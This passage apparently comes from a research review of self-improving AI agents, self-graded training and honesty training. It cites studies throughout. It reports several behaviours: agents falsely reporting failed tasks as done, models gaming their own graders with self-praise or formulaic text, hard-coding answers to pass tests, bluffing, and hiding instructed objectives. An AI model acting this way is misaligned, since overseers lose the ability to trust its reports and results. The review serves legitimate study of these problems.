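ACE can run without labels, but Asgari and colleagues found that the "no ground truth" setting in the released code still uses correctness to steer the loop and only hides the right answer from the reflecting model. The same kind of help caused the dispute over self-correction. For their comparison, Asgari and colleagues built a version that never used the true result. They also tested a version that started with ten attempts marked right or wrong, about as many as an expert might grade while setting up an agent.

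The experiments used GPT-5.5 on two benchmarks. In tau2-bench, agents deal with simulated airline, retail and telecom customers and must follow company policy. In AppWorld, agents write code to operate everyday apps. The table also includes SelfSuite, which the researchers designed themselves.

| Method | Overall | tau2-bench | AppWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain agent | 76.4% | 74.4% | 78.4% |
| ACE, no labels | 81.2% | 71.2% | 91.2% |
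| ACE, ten labels | 84.0% | 77.6% | 90.4% |
| SelfSuite, no labels | 82.4% | 78.4% | 86.4% |
| SelfSuite, ten labels | 84.4% | 79.2% | 89.6% |

Without labels, ACE did well on AppWorld, where code that crashes gives the agent an outside signal. On tau2-bench, breaking a policy produces no error message, and ACE scored slightly lower than an agent with no playbook. In a second set of runs it again scored lower, 74.6% against 77.7%. Both gaps are too small to show that the playbook did harm, but there is no sign that it helped. The ten labels raised ACE's score on tau2-bench by 6.4 points, but with only five repeats of 25 tasks, the 95% confidence interval runs from −5.0 to 17.8.

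### An evaluator written once

SelfSuite tries to make self-judgment safer by setting the standard before the work begins. The agent's own model reads the public materials, such as the policy document and tool descriptions, and writes one to three judges. One might check whether the requested change was made, and another whether the agent broke a policy. The judges then stay the same for the whole deployment.

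After each attempt, the system looks up what changed in the database and gives the judges that evidence along with the transcript. If the attempt fails, the agent gets a short account of the problem and one more try. The second attempt replaces the first only if it passes or scores higher by a clear margin. Self-Refine, by contrast, normally submits its last version even if an earlier one was better.

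The retry was the most important part. Removing it lowered the score by 7.8 points overall and 14.9 on tau2-bench, and the score fell in all five repeats. The freshly written evaluators were strict, passing only 6% of airline tasks although the agent succeeded on about two-thirds. Retries rarely replaced a good first attempt, so this strictness wasted computation more than it reduced accuracy. In single runs, success rose from 62.0% to 66.0% on airline tasks and from 70.2% to 76.3% on telecom tasks.

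With ten labels, the evaluators became less strict. They passed about 75% of correct attempts and between 13% and 53% of wrong ones, depending on the kind of task. Retrying helped most in telecom, which had the lowest rate of false passes.

However, the labels may have contributed little to SelfSuite's two-point rise. They changed the evaluator only for retail tasks, but most of the rise came on AppWorld. In the version without labels, Asgari and colleagues wrote a new evaluator for each repeat, so some evaluators may simply have been better than others.

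A version that kept revising its criteria during deployment did no better than the version with frozen criteria. In a related test, Asgari and colleagues gave ACE a playbook built from labelled attempts and then let it keep learning from its own judgments. It scored 3.2 points lower on tau2-bench than it did with the same playbook left unchanged, though this version of ACE was prone to context collapse. Both results favour freezing, but neither is strong evidence, and they leave open whether careful revision could help.

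Freezing also can't supply judgment that a model lacks. On telecom tasks, Claude Opus 4.8's judges gave failed attempts about the same scores as successful ones, though always choosing the better attempt would have raised success by 18 points. SelfSuite also makes more model calls than the other methods, and the comparison doesn't adjust for this.

### Lessons that stop being true

A lesson that was correct when an agent stored it can be wrong by the time the agent uses it. *Experience Rot* (Xu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a small calendar, task list and mail service whose interfaces changed without warning. In one test, an agent scheduled a meeting and listed the participants under "attendees". The service then renamed that field "guests", and the description shown to the agent included the new name, but the agent wrote "attendees" again. The service accepted the request but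 ignored the unknown field, so it stored a meeting with no participants. The agent told the user that the meeting was scheduled.

Xu and colleagues compared agents with no experience, agents with experience of the current version, and agents with experience of the old one. They kept only earlier attempts that had really succeeded, so a better judge wouldn't have prevented the harm.

When the documentation left out a detail, such as whether priority 1 or priority 4 was the highest, novices succeeded on 63% of tasks by following their usual assumptions. Agents with valid experience succeeded on all of them, and agents with out-of-date experience on 23%. With complete documentation, novices succeeded on 88% to 100% of tasks, depending on the kind of change, and agents with out-of-date experience on 26% to 49%. The experienced agents rarely looked anything up before acting. They also reported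 the task as done in 347 of 348 failed runs with complete documentation, so a loop that relied on those reports would store those failures as successes.

The problem occurred whether the experience was in the conversation, a memory file, retrieved notes or a saved script, but it was worst in the conversation. It also grew with practice, with agents that had out-of-date experience succeeding 46% of the time after one earlier task and 26% after ten.

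Warning agents that the service had been updated raised their success rate only from 46% to 50%. An instruction to read the documentation lowered it to 29% when placed in the system prompt but raised it to 99% when placed next to the user's request. That worked only if the documentation contained the answer. Telling agents to check what the service had stored before reporting success worked more generally. Their success rate was then 91% with complete documentation and 69% without it, but they made more than twice as many model calls.

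Rodionov's maze experiments suggest that experience can hurt even when nothing has changed. Working through seven tutorial mazes beforehand lowered GPT-5.5's scores on the target maze at both levels of reasoning effort. The tutorials helped GPT-5.6 Sol at one level and had mixed effects at the other.

Studies of agent memory often use histories that researchers wrote, which can hide the harm. Xu and colleagues wrote a history in which the agent made a correct call and then checked the result. After a change, agents given this history succeeded on 88% of tasks, compared with 46% for agents that had done the earlier task themselves. The agents given the history had also copied the check, and 84% of them looked at the stored result, compared with 30% of the others. When the researchers removed the check from the history, success fell to 58%. A study that used the history with the check would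 have found only about a fifth of the harm.

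## Experiments that train on the model's own grades

Notes help an agent only while it can read them. Training can make an improvement permanent, but it also makes permanent anything else that raised the grade, so much depends on where the grade comes from. Some researchers have used the model's grade of its own work as the reward. Others have had the model comment on its work but used a game, a test suite or an answer key to decide which behaviour to reinforce.

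### Self-rewarding models

Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, started from Llama 2 70B, an open model from Meta. They first trained it on conversations written by people and on examples of graded answers, so that it could both answer and grade. Each round then had four steps:

1. A separate model that never changes, Llama 2-Chat 70B, writes new prompts, and the model being trained writes four answers to each one.
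2. The model being trained grades every answer from 0 to 5.
3. For each prompt, the answer with the highest grade becomes the preferred one and the answer with the lowest grade the rejected one.
4. Training makes the preferred answers more likely relative to the rejected ones, and the new model starts the next round.

GPT-4 compared the model's answers to everyday requests with those of GPT-4 Turbo. The model won 9.9% of these comparisons before any self-graded training, 15.4% after one round and 20.4% after two. Its grades also agreed with human rankings on more pairs, up from 78.7% to 81.7%. But its average answer grew from 1,092 characters to 2,552. Model judges tend to prefer longer answers, so length may explain some of the increase in wins.

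In *Meta-Rewarding Language Models*, Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2024) tried to train the judge as well. They gave the model a third job, comparing two of its own gradings of the same answer and choosing the better one, and used those choices to train its grading. Llama 3 8B's length-adjusted win rate rose from 22.9% to 39.4%. However, the model in its third role soon developed a bias towards whichever grading gave the higher score, and the grades drifted towards 5.

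### A yes-or-no question as the reward

In the most informative experiment on self-graded training, *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) trained models with much simpler questions. These "meta-questions", such as "Is the answer correct?", apply to every answer in a dataset, unlike "Is the answer 5?", which suits only one problem.

The experiment started with Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open model, and GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems. The model wrote six solutions to each problem. The same model, with its current weights, then evaluated each solution by reading the problem, the solution and the final answer, followed by "Is the answer correct?" The reward was the logarithm of the probability that the evaluator gave to "Yes", and it never depended on the known answer. Training made a solution more likely if its reward was above the average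 of the six.

Accuracy rose from about 30% to more than 90%, and across six runs it stayed close to that of a control trained on the known answers. The rapid rise suggests that training mostly brought out skill the model already had, which fits the theory of sharpening.

At this stage it made little difference whether the evaluator changed along with the model or stayed frozen at its starting weights. Frozen SmolLM3 and Gemma 3 evaluators did worse. With either one, accuracy peaked and then declined, as in the earlier invented example of an unchanging grader with a blind spot.

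### The collapse and the repair

Rentschler and Roberts repeated the self-graded run and kept training long after accuracy had levelled off. Accuracy fell sharply while the reward kept rising. The solutions became formulaic and had less and less to do with the problem. Some included the phrase "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer", and others repeated the final answer many times. Rentschler and Roberts attribute this to acquiescence bias, a tendency to answer yes that survey researchers also see in people.

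A developer could stop training before the collapse, but only with some known answers to show when accuracy peaks.

A panel of evaluators didn't prevent the collapse. The researchers averaged the rewards from the model itself and three frozen models from other families. The reward curve became smoother, but the model found empty phrases that most of the panel accepted, and accuracy fell again.

*Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) describes a similar result from a study by Zhou. A model's own judge passed 72% of its answers at first and 94% later, while the share of correct answers stayed at 20%. Even if the judge passed every correct answer, it must have passed at least 65% of the wrong ones at the start and 92% at the end. In the filtering formula, f had risen almost to 1. Judges from other model families also accepted many of these errors.

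Showing the evaluator some known answers did work. For a fraction of the training prompts, Rentschler and Roberts showed the evaluator the correct answer before asking whether the solution was correct. When they did this for 10% of prompts, accuracy stayed stable through the extended training. With 1%, it declined only slightly. One per cent of GSM8K's roughly 7,500 training problems is about 75 answers, which a person could write in a day.

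Surprisingly few known answers are enough. The researchers suggest that these answers anchor the evaluator's idea of correctness. The logarithm in the reward may also help. Suppose, as an invented example, that without the known answer the evaluator gives "Yes" a probability of 0.99 for an empty but confident solution and 0.90 for a sound one. The empty solution would have an advantage of 0.095 in log probability. With the known answer, the evaluator might give a wrong solution 0.0001 and a right one 0.99, a difference of 9.2 in favor of the right one. Known answers on 1% of prompts would almost cancel the empty solution's advantage, and known answers on 10% would outweigh it about ten times over. If the reward were the plain probability, known answers on 1% of prompts would cancel only about a ninth of the advantage.

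The repair needs tasks for which someone can supply a correct answer. It is less useful for training models to write essays or give advice, where developers are most tempted to rely on self-grading.

Known answers can also be the wrong thing to reward. In another experiment, the researchers gave the model each problem with its true answer during training, but with a random answer during testing. Models trained on known answers, or on "Is the answer correct?", learned to justify whatever answer they were given. A third model was trained on a question about whether the solution led logically from the problem to an answer, even a wrong one, and it scored over 80% in the test with random answers.

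Combining the two kinds of reward had mixed results. The researchers trained models on reading-comprehension questions, rewarding one only for correct answers and another also for answers that the evaluator rated as supported by the passage. On a separate test of whether models follow a passage that contradicts common knowledge, the model trained with the combined reward scored 70.4%, compared with 61.8% for the model rewarded only for correct answers. But on the kinds of question used in training, its average accuracy was lower, at 57.0% compared with 62.1%. On DROP, whose questions often require counting or arithmetic, its accuracy was 24.2%, compared with 50.7% for the model rewarded only for correct answers and 33.3% for the untrained model. The evaluator may have marked down answers that the model had to calculate, because the passage didn't state them.

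### Self-praise in the output

Alibaba's Qwen team ran into a similar problem with a much larger system. Its report, *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), describes models that simulate computer environments so that developers can train agents in them. Given an agent's command, such a model predicts what a real terminal, website or phone would show next.

A model judge graded each prediction from 1 to 5 on format, factuality, consistency, realism and quality. The model being trained learned to put praise for itself into its predictions, such as "operation completed successfully with all fields correctly populated". It also repeated key terms from the judge's instructions that tended to raise the grade. This reward hacking is hard to spot because real software prints similar success messages.

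The team used three safeguards:

- For some of the data, a program checked the prediction and gave full marks or none. The judge's grades and the program's verdicts counted towards the reward in a ratio of nine to one.
- The judge's instructions separated content that has only one correct form from content that can vary. The former had to match exactly, so self-praise there earned nothing.
- A strict extraction step passed only the marked prediction to the judge, so praise in the model's reasoning couldn't affect the grade.

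The extraction step can't remove praise in the prediction itself, and the exact-match rule doesn't cover content that may legitimately vary. That leaves the program as the only safeguard that doesn't depend on a model's opinion. The team used all three together, so it's hard to tell how much each contributed.

The team also found that the question they asked the judge affected whether training worked. When they asked whether a prediction could have come from a real environment, the model barely learned. A nearly perfect prediction looks the same as the real output, so the judge's choice between them was close to arbitrary.

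### Reflection with an outside reward

A model can review its work during training without deciding the reward. In *Experiential Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Shi, Chen and colleagues had the model write reflections, as in Reflexion, but used them to produce better training examples:

1. The model attempts a task, and the environment returns feedback and a reward.
2. If the reward is below a threshold, the model writes a reflection on how to improve. It can also see reflections that led to success on earlier tasks.
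3. The model tries again with the reflection in view, and the environment rewards the second attempt.
4. The reflection receives the same reward as the second attempt, and the system stores it if that reward is high enough.
5. Reinforcement learning updates the model on both attempts and on the reflection.
6. The model also trains to reproduce successful second attempts from the task alone, so that it no longer needs the reflection after training.

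A reflection that sounds wise but doesn't help earns nothing, and the model never grades itself.

The researchers tested this on two grid games and a set of questions that required searching for information. In FrozenLake, the player must cross a grid without falling into a hole. In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets, and one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. The researchers didn't give the model the rules of either game. To keep the amount of training similar, they gave ordinary reinforcement learning ten attempts per task and the new method five first attempts and five second attempts.

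| Model and task | Ordinary training | Full method | No stored reflections | Retry without a written reflection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, FrozenLake | 0.86 | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.60 |
| Qwen3-4B, questions | 0.45 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.48 |
| Qwen3-4B, Sokoban | 0.06 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.59 |
| Olmo-3-7B, FrozenLake | 0.39 | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.54 |
| Olmo-3-7B, questions | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.46 |
| Olmo-3-7B, Sokoban | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.06 |

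The figures are average rewards, with a maximum of 1. In the last column, the model saw its whole first attempt and a general instruction to do better, but didn't write a reflection.

Reflection accounts for only part of Qwen3-4B's large gain on Sokoban. The method achieved 0.53 of the 0.81 rise without a written reflection, presumably because a second attempt produces more successes to learn from. The reflection added the other 0.28. On FrozenLake, though, retrying without a reflection was much worse than ordinary training for the same model, so the second attempt was worthwhile only with the reflection. The gains on questions were smaller, and for Olmo-3-7B they may be noise.

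Storing reflections helped much less than writing them. Storage made a clear difference only for Qwen3-4B on FrozenLake. Olmo-3-7B did slightly better on Sokoban without stored reflections. Shi and colleagues suggest that a weaker model may save inaccurate reflections early and keep reusing them.

### RetroAgent

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *RetroAgent*, let the model's own rating back into the reward, but only on top of the environment's verdict. After each attempt, the model estimates what share of the subtasks it completed, predicts whether the attempt succeeded, and writes a lesson. An agent that found the right product in a simulated shop but failed to buy it might get partial credit. The bonus for an attempt is

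max(0, φ − Φ),

where φ is the model's estimate of its progress and Φ is the highest success rate that any earlier group of attempts at the same task achieved. Suppose the best earlier group succeeded 25% of the time, and the model estimates that a failed attempt completed 60% of the subtasks. The bonus is 0.35. Once a group has succeeded 75% of the time, the same estimate earns nothing.

The self-rating therefore loses influence as the agent starts to succeed. But on a task it never solves, Φ stays at zero and the full self-rating counts. This is useful if the estimates are accurate, because in ordinary training the agent learns nothing from a group of attempts that all fail. If the estimates are wrong, the agent can earn rewards for progress it hasn't made. Zhang and colleagues prove that the bonus favours attempts whose estimated progress is above the threshold, but the proof holds whether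 or not the estimates are right.

Results from the environment have more influence on the lessons. Each lesson has a usefulness score, which rises when an attempt that used it succeeds and falls when one fails. The agent retrieves lessons by similarity and usefulness, with a bonus for those it has rarely tried. A convincing but harmful lesson should therefore be retrieved less often over time, which wouldn't be expected if the memory relied on the model's own scores. Half of the training attempts use no lessons, so the agent also learns to work without them.

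In one version, the model sees the true outcome and a contrasting earlier attempt when it reflects. In the other, training also improves the reflections by rewarding correct predictions of success or failure. The reward for a correct prediction equals the environment's reward for the attempt. If a failed attempt earns zero, correctly predicting failure also earns zero, so a model could always predict success without losing any reward.

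The table gives success rates for Qwen2.5-7B. GRPO is a standard form of reinforcement learning that compares several attempts at the same task. GiGPO refines GRPO by also assigning credit to individual steps.

| Task | GRPO | GiGPO | RetroAgent | RetroAgent with trained reflection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Household tasks | 77.3% | 90.8% | 91.7% | 95.6% |
| Online shopping | 66.9% | 72.8% | 78.9% | 82.3% |
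| Sokoban | 11.2% | 21.9% | 32.6% | 38.3% |
| Minesweeper | 39.3% | 41.1% | 47.9% | 48.2% |

RetroAgent beat GRPO on every task, but GiGPO is a stronger baseline. On household tasks, GiGPO came within a point of RetroAgent's basic version without using reflection, so the gain over GRPO there is not good evidence that reflection was necessary. RetroAgent's advantage on Sokoban is more convincing. Training the reflections added 3 to 6 points on three of the tasks and almost nothing on Minesweeper.

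### Training only on the explanation

Light, Cui and colleagues (2026) removed the reward altogether in *Shockingly Simple Self-Retrospection Improves Agentic Models Without RL*. An agent attempts a software repair, and the same model then writes several explanations of what happened, called retrospections. Each is supposed to cover an important assumption or decision, the evidence for or against it, any correction, and when the lesson applies. Training then makes the model more likely to write these retrospections when given the record of the attempt, but doesn't train it to repeat any of its actions. Later attempts include no notes.

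The researchers compared the new method with GRPO, starting from Qwen3.5-4B. To make the comparison fair to GRPO, they kept only training problems that the starting model sometimes solved and sometimes failed. On SWE-bench Verified, the starting model solved 44.2% of the tasks. The new method reached 49.2% after 20 updates, and GRPO reached 48.0% after 40. On the harder SWE-bench Pro, GRPO raised the score from 23.9% to 25.3%, while the paper gives the new method's result as 26.8% in one place and 29.0% in another.

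The difference of 1.2 points on SWE-bench Verified is six tasks out of 500, too few to show that retrospection is better than GRPO. Retrospection's speed is more impressive. After ten updates and 1.29 hours of training with it, the model solved 49.0% of the tasks, whereas GRPO took 8.30 hours to reach 48.0%. With a larger model, Qwen3.5-9B, retrospection again scored slightly higher, 58.8% against 55.8%, and again took much less time.

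When Light and colleagues didn't tell the model whether its attempt had passed the final test, the result after 20 updates was again 49.2%. The model still had outside evidence, because it had seen the output of its commands and of any tests it ran itself. But nobody filtered the explanations for accuracy, so a mistaken one would have counted as much as a correct one.

Several comparisons suggest that the content of the explanations matters. When the model was asked how it could have solved a task more directly, its later attempts took 13% fewer steps, although the training didn't penalise length. In a test of a single update, doubling the weight of the parts of the text that cited evidence or made corrections raised success on the training problems from 50.6% to about 54%. Freezing the model that wrote the retrospections while the agent improved lowered the result on SWE-bench Verified from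 49.2% to 47.4%, a difference of only nine tasks.

The evidence that the method can teach a model to solve tasks beyond its reach is weaker. The researchers trained separate models on single tasks that the starting model had failed 64 times out of 64. After 40 updates, the success rates on two of them were 1.75% and 3.29%. But a model with a true success rate of 1.75% would fail 64 times in a row about a third of the time, and one with a rate of 3.29% would do so about one time in eight. The starting model may already have been able to solve these tasks occasionally.

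Progress also levelled off after about 20 updates. The researchers suspect that the retrospections became repetitive as the model returned to familiar problems. It isn't clear what much longer training would do. In the experiments with meta-questions, the damage appeared only after accuracy had levelled off.

### How independent the evaluations are

A rising score can mislead readers as well as developers. Chen and colleagues examined 90 studies, available by October 2026, that described their own systems as recursive self-improvement. By their count, 60% of the studies tested the result on tasks that had played no part in choosing the model, the settings or the version to report. Only 22% ran the whole loop at least twice and evaluated each run this way.

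Both figures are probably too high. An AI assistant read the studies first, and a person independently coded a random sample of 30. A third reader, who didn't know whose coding was whose, sided with the person in 174 of their 177 disagreements. Among the self-improvement studies in that sample, 45% used independent tasks and 14% evaluated repeated runs.

Independent tasks matter because choosing the best of many noisy scores produces an apparent gain even when nothing has improved. Chen and colleagues calculate this effect for a loop that tries 99 changes, none of which helps. If the errors in the scores are independent and normally distributed, the loop accepts about four of the changes, and the reported gain averages 2.5 times the standard error of a single score. With a standard error of 2 points, the system would appear to gain 5 points on average, although a fresh test would show no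 average gain.

The final grader must also be independent of the grader used in training. If training increases a bias in the judge's scores, and the final grader shares a fraction λ of that bias, the reported gain is too high by λ times the increase. In one system in the audit, a single model acted as agent, evaluator and optimiser. Its scores from model judges rose, but its results on two benchmarks with executable tests were flat. In another system, a trained proof-writer beat a human-designed one only when the grading panel included the system's own grader. Without that grader, the trained proof-writer scored 4.03 and the human-designed one scored 4.08.

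By these standards, the self-rewarding models have the weakest support of the methods described here. A different model judged their answers, but it probably shared their preference for longer ones. Wu and colleagues adjusted for length, but Chen and colleagues point out that Wu's team also compared length-control settings on the same benchmark they used to report their results.

The early gain from "Is the answer correct?" is better supported. It was measured against known answers, the model saw each training problem only once, and the result held over six runs. Checking against known answers also revealed the collapse, which the model's own grades would not have shown.

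The final scores for Experiential Reinforcement Learning and RetroAgent were based on task success, so a flattering self-rating couldn't raise them directly. Those scores show skill at the particular games and tasks, not a general ability to learn from reflection. Training on retrospections used one collection of software problems, and executable tests then graded the model on others. The two methods' headline scores in that experiment come from different points in training, which is the main reason to doubt the comparison. GRPO's score had fallen from 48.0% to 46.0% by its ninetieth update, so the choice of when to stop changed it by more than the 1.2 points between the methods.

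## Experiments that train models to report honestly

The training methods in the previous section reward better work, but they do little to reward honest reports of bad work. In RetroAgent, for example, a model that correctly predicted its own failure could earn nothing for the prediction.

### One reward or two

Suppose an agent can't solve a coding task, so it hard-codes the answers that the tests expect, and is then asked whether it followed its instructions. Suppose also that the grader detects hard-coding 20% of the time, scoring the work 0 when it does and 1 otherwise, so the shortcut earns 0.8 on average. If the same grader also reads the agent's report and gives 0 to work the agent admits it hard-coded, an honest report lowers the agent's average score from 0.8 to 0.

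The developer could instead grade the work and the report separately. The grader of the work never sees the report. A second grader compares the report with the record of the run and scores it 1 if accurate and 0 if false, but this grader misses 40% of false denials.

| Average reward | Agent admits the shortcut | Agent denies it |
|---|---|---|
| One grade for work and report | 0 | 0.8 |
| Separate grade for the work | 0.8 | 0.8 |
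| Separate grade for the report | 1 | 0.4 |

Training now favours admitting shortcuts, even if the second grader is imperfect. The developer could also add an honesty bonus to the single grade, but it would have to exceed 0.8. The right size depends on how often the grader misses shortcuts, which the developer usually doesn't know.

Separate rewards don't discourage the shortcut itself. An agent that hard-codes the answers and admits it earns 1.8 in total, while one that tries honestly, fails and says so earns 1. The developer learns about the cheating, but penalizing agents for what they admit would amount to using a single reward again.

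The separation is also incomplete, because the same weights produce the work and the report, so training on one can affect the other. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, use a general approximation for this effect. Training on one response changes the log-odds (the logarithm of the odds) of another in proportion to the overlap between their gradients, the weight changes that would make each response more likely. Suppose training on reports raises the log-odds of admitting a fault by 1, while training on the work raises the log-odds of sounding faultless by 4. If 30% of the second effect carries over to the reports, it lowers the log-odds of an admission by 1.2. The net change is a fall of 0.2, so the model becomes slightly more likely to deny the fault.

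### Rewarding a claim that no test can confirm

The second grader may also be unable to check one of the possible answers. Bottman and Oblomkov had models read short Python functions and call each one correct or buggy. A model that reported a bug had to supply an input on which the function failed, which a program could confirm. But no test can prove that a function is correct, so "correct" always earned a fixed amount b, even for a buggy function. A bug report earned r if the input made the function fail and nothing otherwise.

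If a model's inputs work with probability p, reporting the bug earns an average reward of pr, where r is the reward for a report whose input works. Reporting earns more than bluffing only when pr is greater than b, the reward for a bluff. Before reinforcement learning, one model's inputs worked 73.5% of the time. If r and b were both 1, that model would average 0.735 for an honest report and 1 for a bluff. For honest reports to earn more on average, r would have to be more than 1.36 times b.

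This simple rule predicted the results fairly well. Across seven set-ups, which also included logic puzzles and school mathematics, no run with pr above b ended with the model mostly bluffing. Some runs slightly below the threshold also stayed honest, because the model got better at finding evidence before bluffing took over. In one set-up where honesty collapsed, a simple classifier could still identify the right answer from the model's internal activity, so the model still had the knowledge but had stopped reporting it.

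A larger reward for reporting bugs isn't always better. When that reward (pr) was three times b, two code models called correct programs correct only 45% and 52% of the time. A developer who heavily rewards agents for admitting faults should expect some of them to admit faults that don't exist.

These models judged programs that others had written, but an agent reporting on its own patch has similar incentives. It can prove that the patch fails on a particular input, but it usually can't prove that the patch works on every input.

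### Scoring a stated probability

When the report is a probability and someone later learns the outcome, the developer can make honesty optimal by charging the model its squared error. If the true chance of success is p and the model says q, the average cost is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)².

The first term on the right does not depend on the model's answer, and the second is zero only when q equals p. Absolute error looks similar but rewards exaggeration, so the choice of rule matters. The table shows the average penalty when the true chance of success is 0.3.

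| Stated chance | Squared error | Absolute error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 0.3 | 0.21 | 0.42 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 0.57 | 0.66 |

A model with a 0.3 chance of success minimizes its expected squared error by reporting 0.3, but it minimizes its expected absolute error by reporting 0.

Squared error also creates a temptation if it is the only reward. A model can give a deliberately wrong answer, say that its chance of being right is 0, and pay nothing. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, therefore subtracted the squared error from an ordinary reward for correctness:

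reward = c − (q − c)²,

where c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A model that states its chances honestly then earns p² on average. An answer with a 30% chance earns 0.09 and one with a 60% chance earns 0.36, while the deliberate error still earns 0. The model does best by giving its most likely answer and rating it honestly.

The logarithmic score also makes honest probabilities optimal, but it wouldn't have worked here. An honest answer with a 30% chance of being correct would have averaged about −0.31, so the deliberate error would have scored better.

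Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions that required combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed some of the necessary paragraphs so that the model had good reason to be unsure. They trained other copies on mathematics. Calibration error in the table is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy, after grouping answers by confidence.

| Test | Reward | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC |
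|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions like those in training | Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| | With squared error | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 |
| Six other sets of questions | Correctness only | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| | With squared error | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |
| Mathematics, after training on it | Correctness only | 72.9% | 0.26 | 0.47 |
| | With squared error | 72.7% | 0.10 | 0.67 |

The training improved discrimination as well as calibration, which a simple rescaling would not have done, with almost no loss of accuracy. Most of the improvement came from the reward. Asking the ordinary model to analyse its uncertainty before rating itself lowered its calibration error on the first test only from 0.37 to 0.34, while the trained model's error was 0.09 even without that analysis.

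On unfamiliar questions, the calibration error was still 0.21, and the model sometimes gave high confidence to contradictory answers. In mathematics, a separate classifier trained to predict which answers were right had the same calibration error and a higher AUROC, 0.78, but it required running a second large model. *RL-ARC* (2026) builds on the method by also using the confidence a model expresses while reasoning.

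The method needs an outcome check for every training question, and it trains only self-ratings, not self-reports.

### Learning to admit mistakes from examples

Developers can also train a model on examples of honest self-reports. In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2026) trained GPT-4.1 on 770 short conversations. The model answered a school-level question correctly in half and incorrectly in the other half. The user then asked whether the answer was true, and the model always replied honestly. The training covered both replies, so the model learned to make mistakes as well as to admit them.

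They then tested it on much longer tasks, lasting 20 to 150 turns, in which instructions gave it a hidden objective and told it not to reveal this. In one task, it had to book travel for visitors and secretly choose only American Airlines flights, even though they cost far more. When asked afterwards to answer either that it had hidden goals or that it had none, the untrained model always denied having any. The trained model almost always admitted it, and it falsely admitted to hidden goals in at most 1% of runs that had no hidden objective. Training raised the model's F1 score, which combines the share of hidden objectives it admitted with the share of admissions that were true, from 0 to 0.98.

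Follow-up questions recovered 28% to 100% of the details from the trained model, depending on the task, and none from the untrained model. Asking the trained model whether its behaviour could cause harm worked less well than asking about hidden goals. Li and colleagues suggest that some of the objectives weren't obviously harmful, and that earlier training may have made the model reluctant to describe itself as harmful.

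It is impressive that so little training on trivia carried over to long tasks. But the model was mostly reporting its instructions, which were still in the conversation, and it reported them whether or not it had achieved the objective. Someone reviewing finished work needs to know what the agent did, as well as what it was told to do.

Anthropic's honesty training covers more kinds of concealment. In *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques*, Wang, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained Claude models on honest replies to questions about deceptive instructions and earlier lies. In one example, the model had told a driver with grinding brakes to keep driving as normal. When the driver asked whether it had played down the danger, the honest reply in the training data was that it had.

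The researchers tested the training in five unrelated settings. Two used Claude Sonnet 3.7 as released, in situations that put it under pressure to answer falsely. In the other three, the researchers had trained models to hide a secret instruction, a learned goal or their mathematical ability. The average honesty rate rose from 27% to 52%, and to 65% with an added prompt asking for honesty. Training on ordinary code, instructions or web text had clearly less effect, so the models weren't simply forgetting how to lie.

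The researchers chose settings where the models were often dishonest, and for one setting they kept only questions that Claude answered falsely under pressure, so the starting figure of 27% doesn't estimate how often Claude lies. The result was also weaker than average for the model with a learned goal, which is the case that matters most for finding problems that nobody instructed the model to have. Honesty training raised that model's honesty rate to 36%, compared with 10% from prompting.

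Wang and colleagues also tried to separate honesty from the rest of the model's behaviour by training it to be honest only in a specially marked reply. They hoped this reply would have the model's knowledge without its tendency to lie. The model still lied there about some of the same things, and training the marked reply to be honest made its ordinary replies more honest too. Neither giving the marked reply a distinctive style nor training the ordinary replies to lie separated the two. This is direct evidence that habits transfer between outputs produced by the same weights, although some of the transfer here was desirable.

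Simply asking the model to classify its own earlier statements detected lies with an AUROC of 0.82, and honesty training and prompting raised this to 0.88. Quoting the conversation in a separate request worked better than asking a follow-up question within the conversation, as expected from self-attribution bias.

### What confession training improves

In its confessions experiment of December 2025, OpenAI trained GPT-5-Thinking with separate rewards for its answers and its confessions. After the model answered, OpenAI used a fixed prompt to ask it to list the explicit and implicit instructions it should have followed, say how far it had complied with them, and note any uncertainties. A model judge rewarded this confession for accuracy. Dietz, Wale and colleagues (2026), in *Split Personality Training*, note that this reward did not depend on task performance and that the confessions missed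 little misbehaviour.

OpenAI added these requests to its usual reinforcement learning tasks, which it hadn't designed to make the model lie. It then tested the model in other situations where models sometimes cheat, make things up or deliberately answer badly. Before this training, the model already confessed to much of this behavior, and afterward it confessed to slightly more.

Sam Marks, who worked on Anthropic's honesty training, doubts that this improvement was in honesty. He argues that training can correct dishonesty only where the model would otherwise have been dishonest. He reports an unpublished variant of Li and colleagues' experiment that trained the model only on the honest second reply, not on the mistakes before it. Before this training, the model already gave honest second replies every time, and the training had almost no effect elsewhere.

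OpenAI's training tasks did not clearly encourage false confessions, and the tests encouraged misbehaviour but not necessarily hiding it. The researchers found confusion and ambiguity in the trained model's inaccurate confessions, but no deliberate omissions. Gabe Wu, who worked on the experiment, says the untrained model made none either. Marks therefore thinks the model probably became more thorough, or otherwise better at writing confessions, without becoming more honest.

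At first he also suspected that the model had learned to write confessions that the judge used in training would score highly. He dropped this idea after Wu explained that the tests used a different question, which asked whether the confession admitted a specific kind of misbehaviour. But Wu pointed out a subtler version of the problem. The training judge tended to give longer confessions higher scores, and a longer confession is more likely to mention whatever the test checks for. If length affected the test results in this way, the model should also confess more often when it has done nothing wrong, and there was a slight increase of this kind on some tests.

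Boaz Barak, another of the OpenAI researchers, accepts that the tests weren't designed to provoke dishonest confessions and that the model's confessions were already good before training. But he considers the confessions after training better and more precise, and wants to see what happens with more training. Wu agrees that greater thoroughness may explain the gains but doesn't rule out a gain in honesty.

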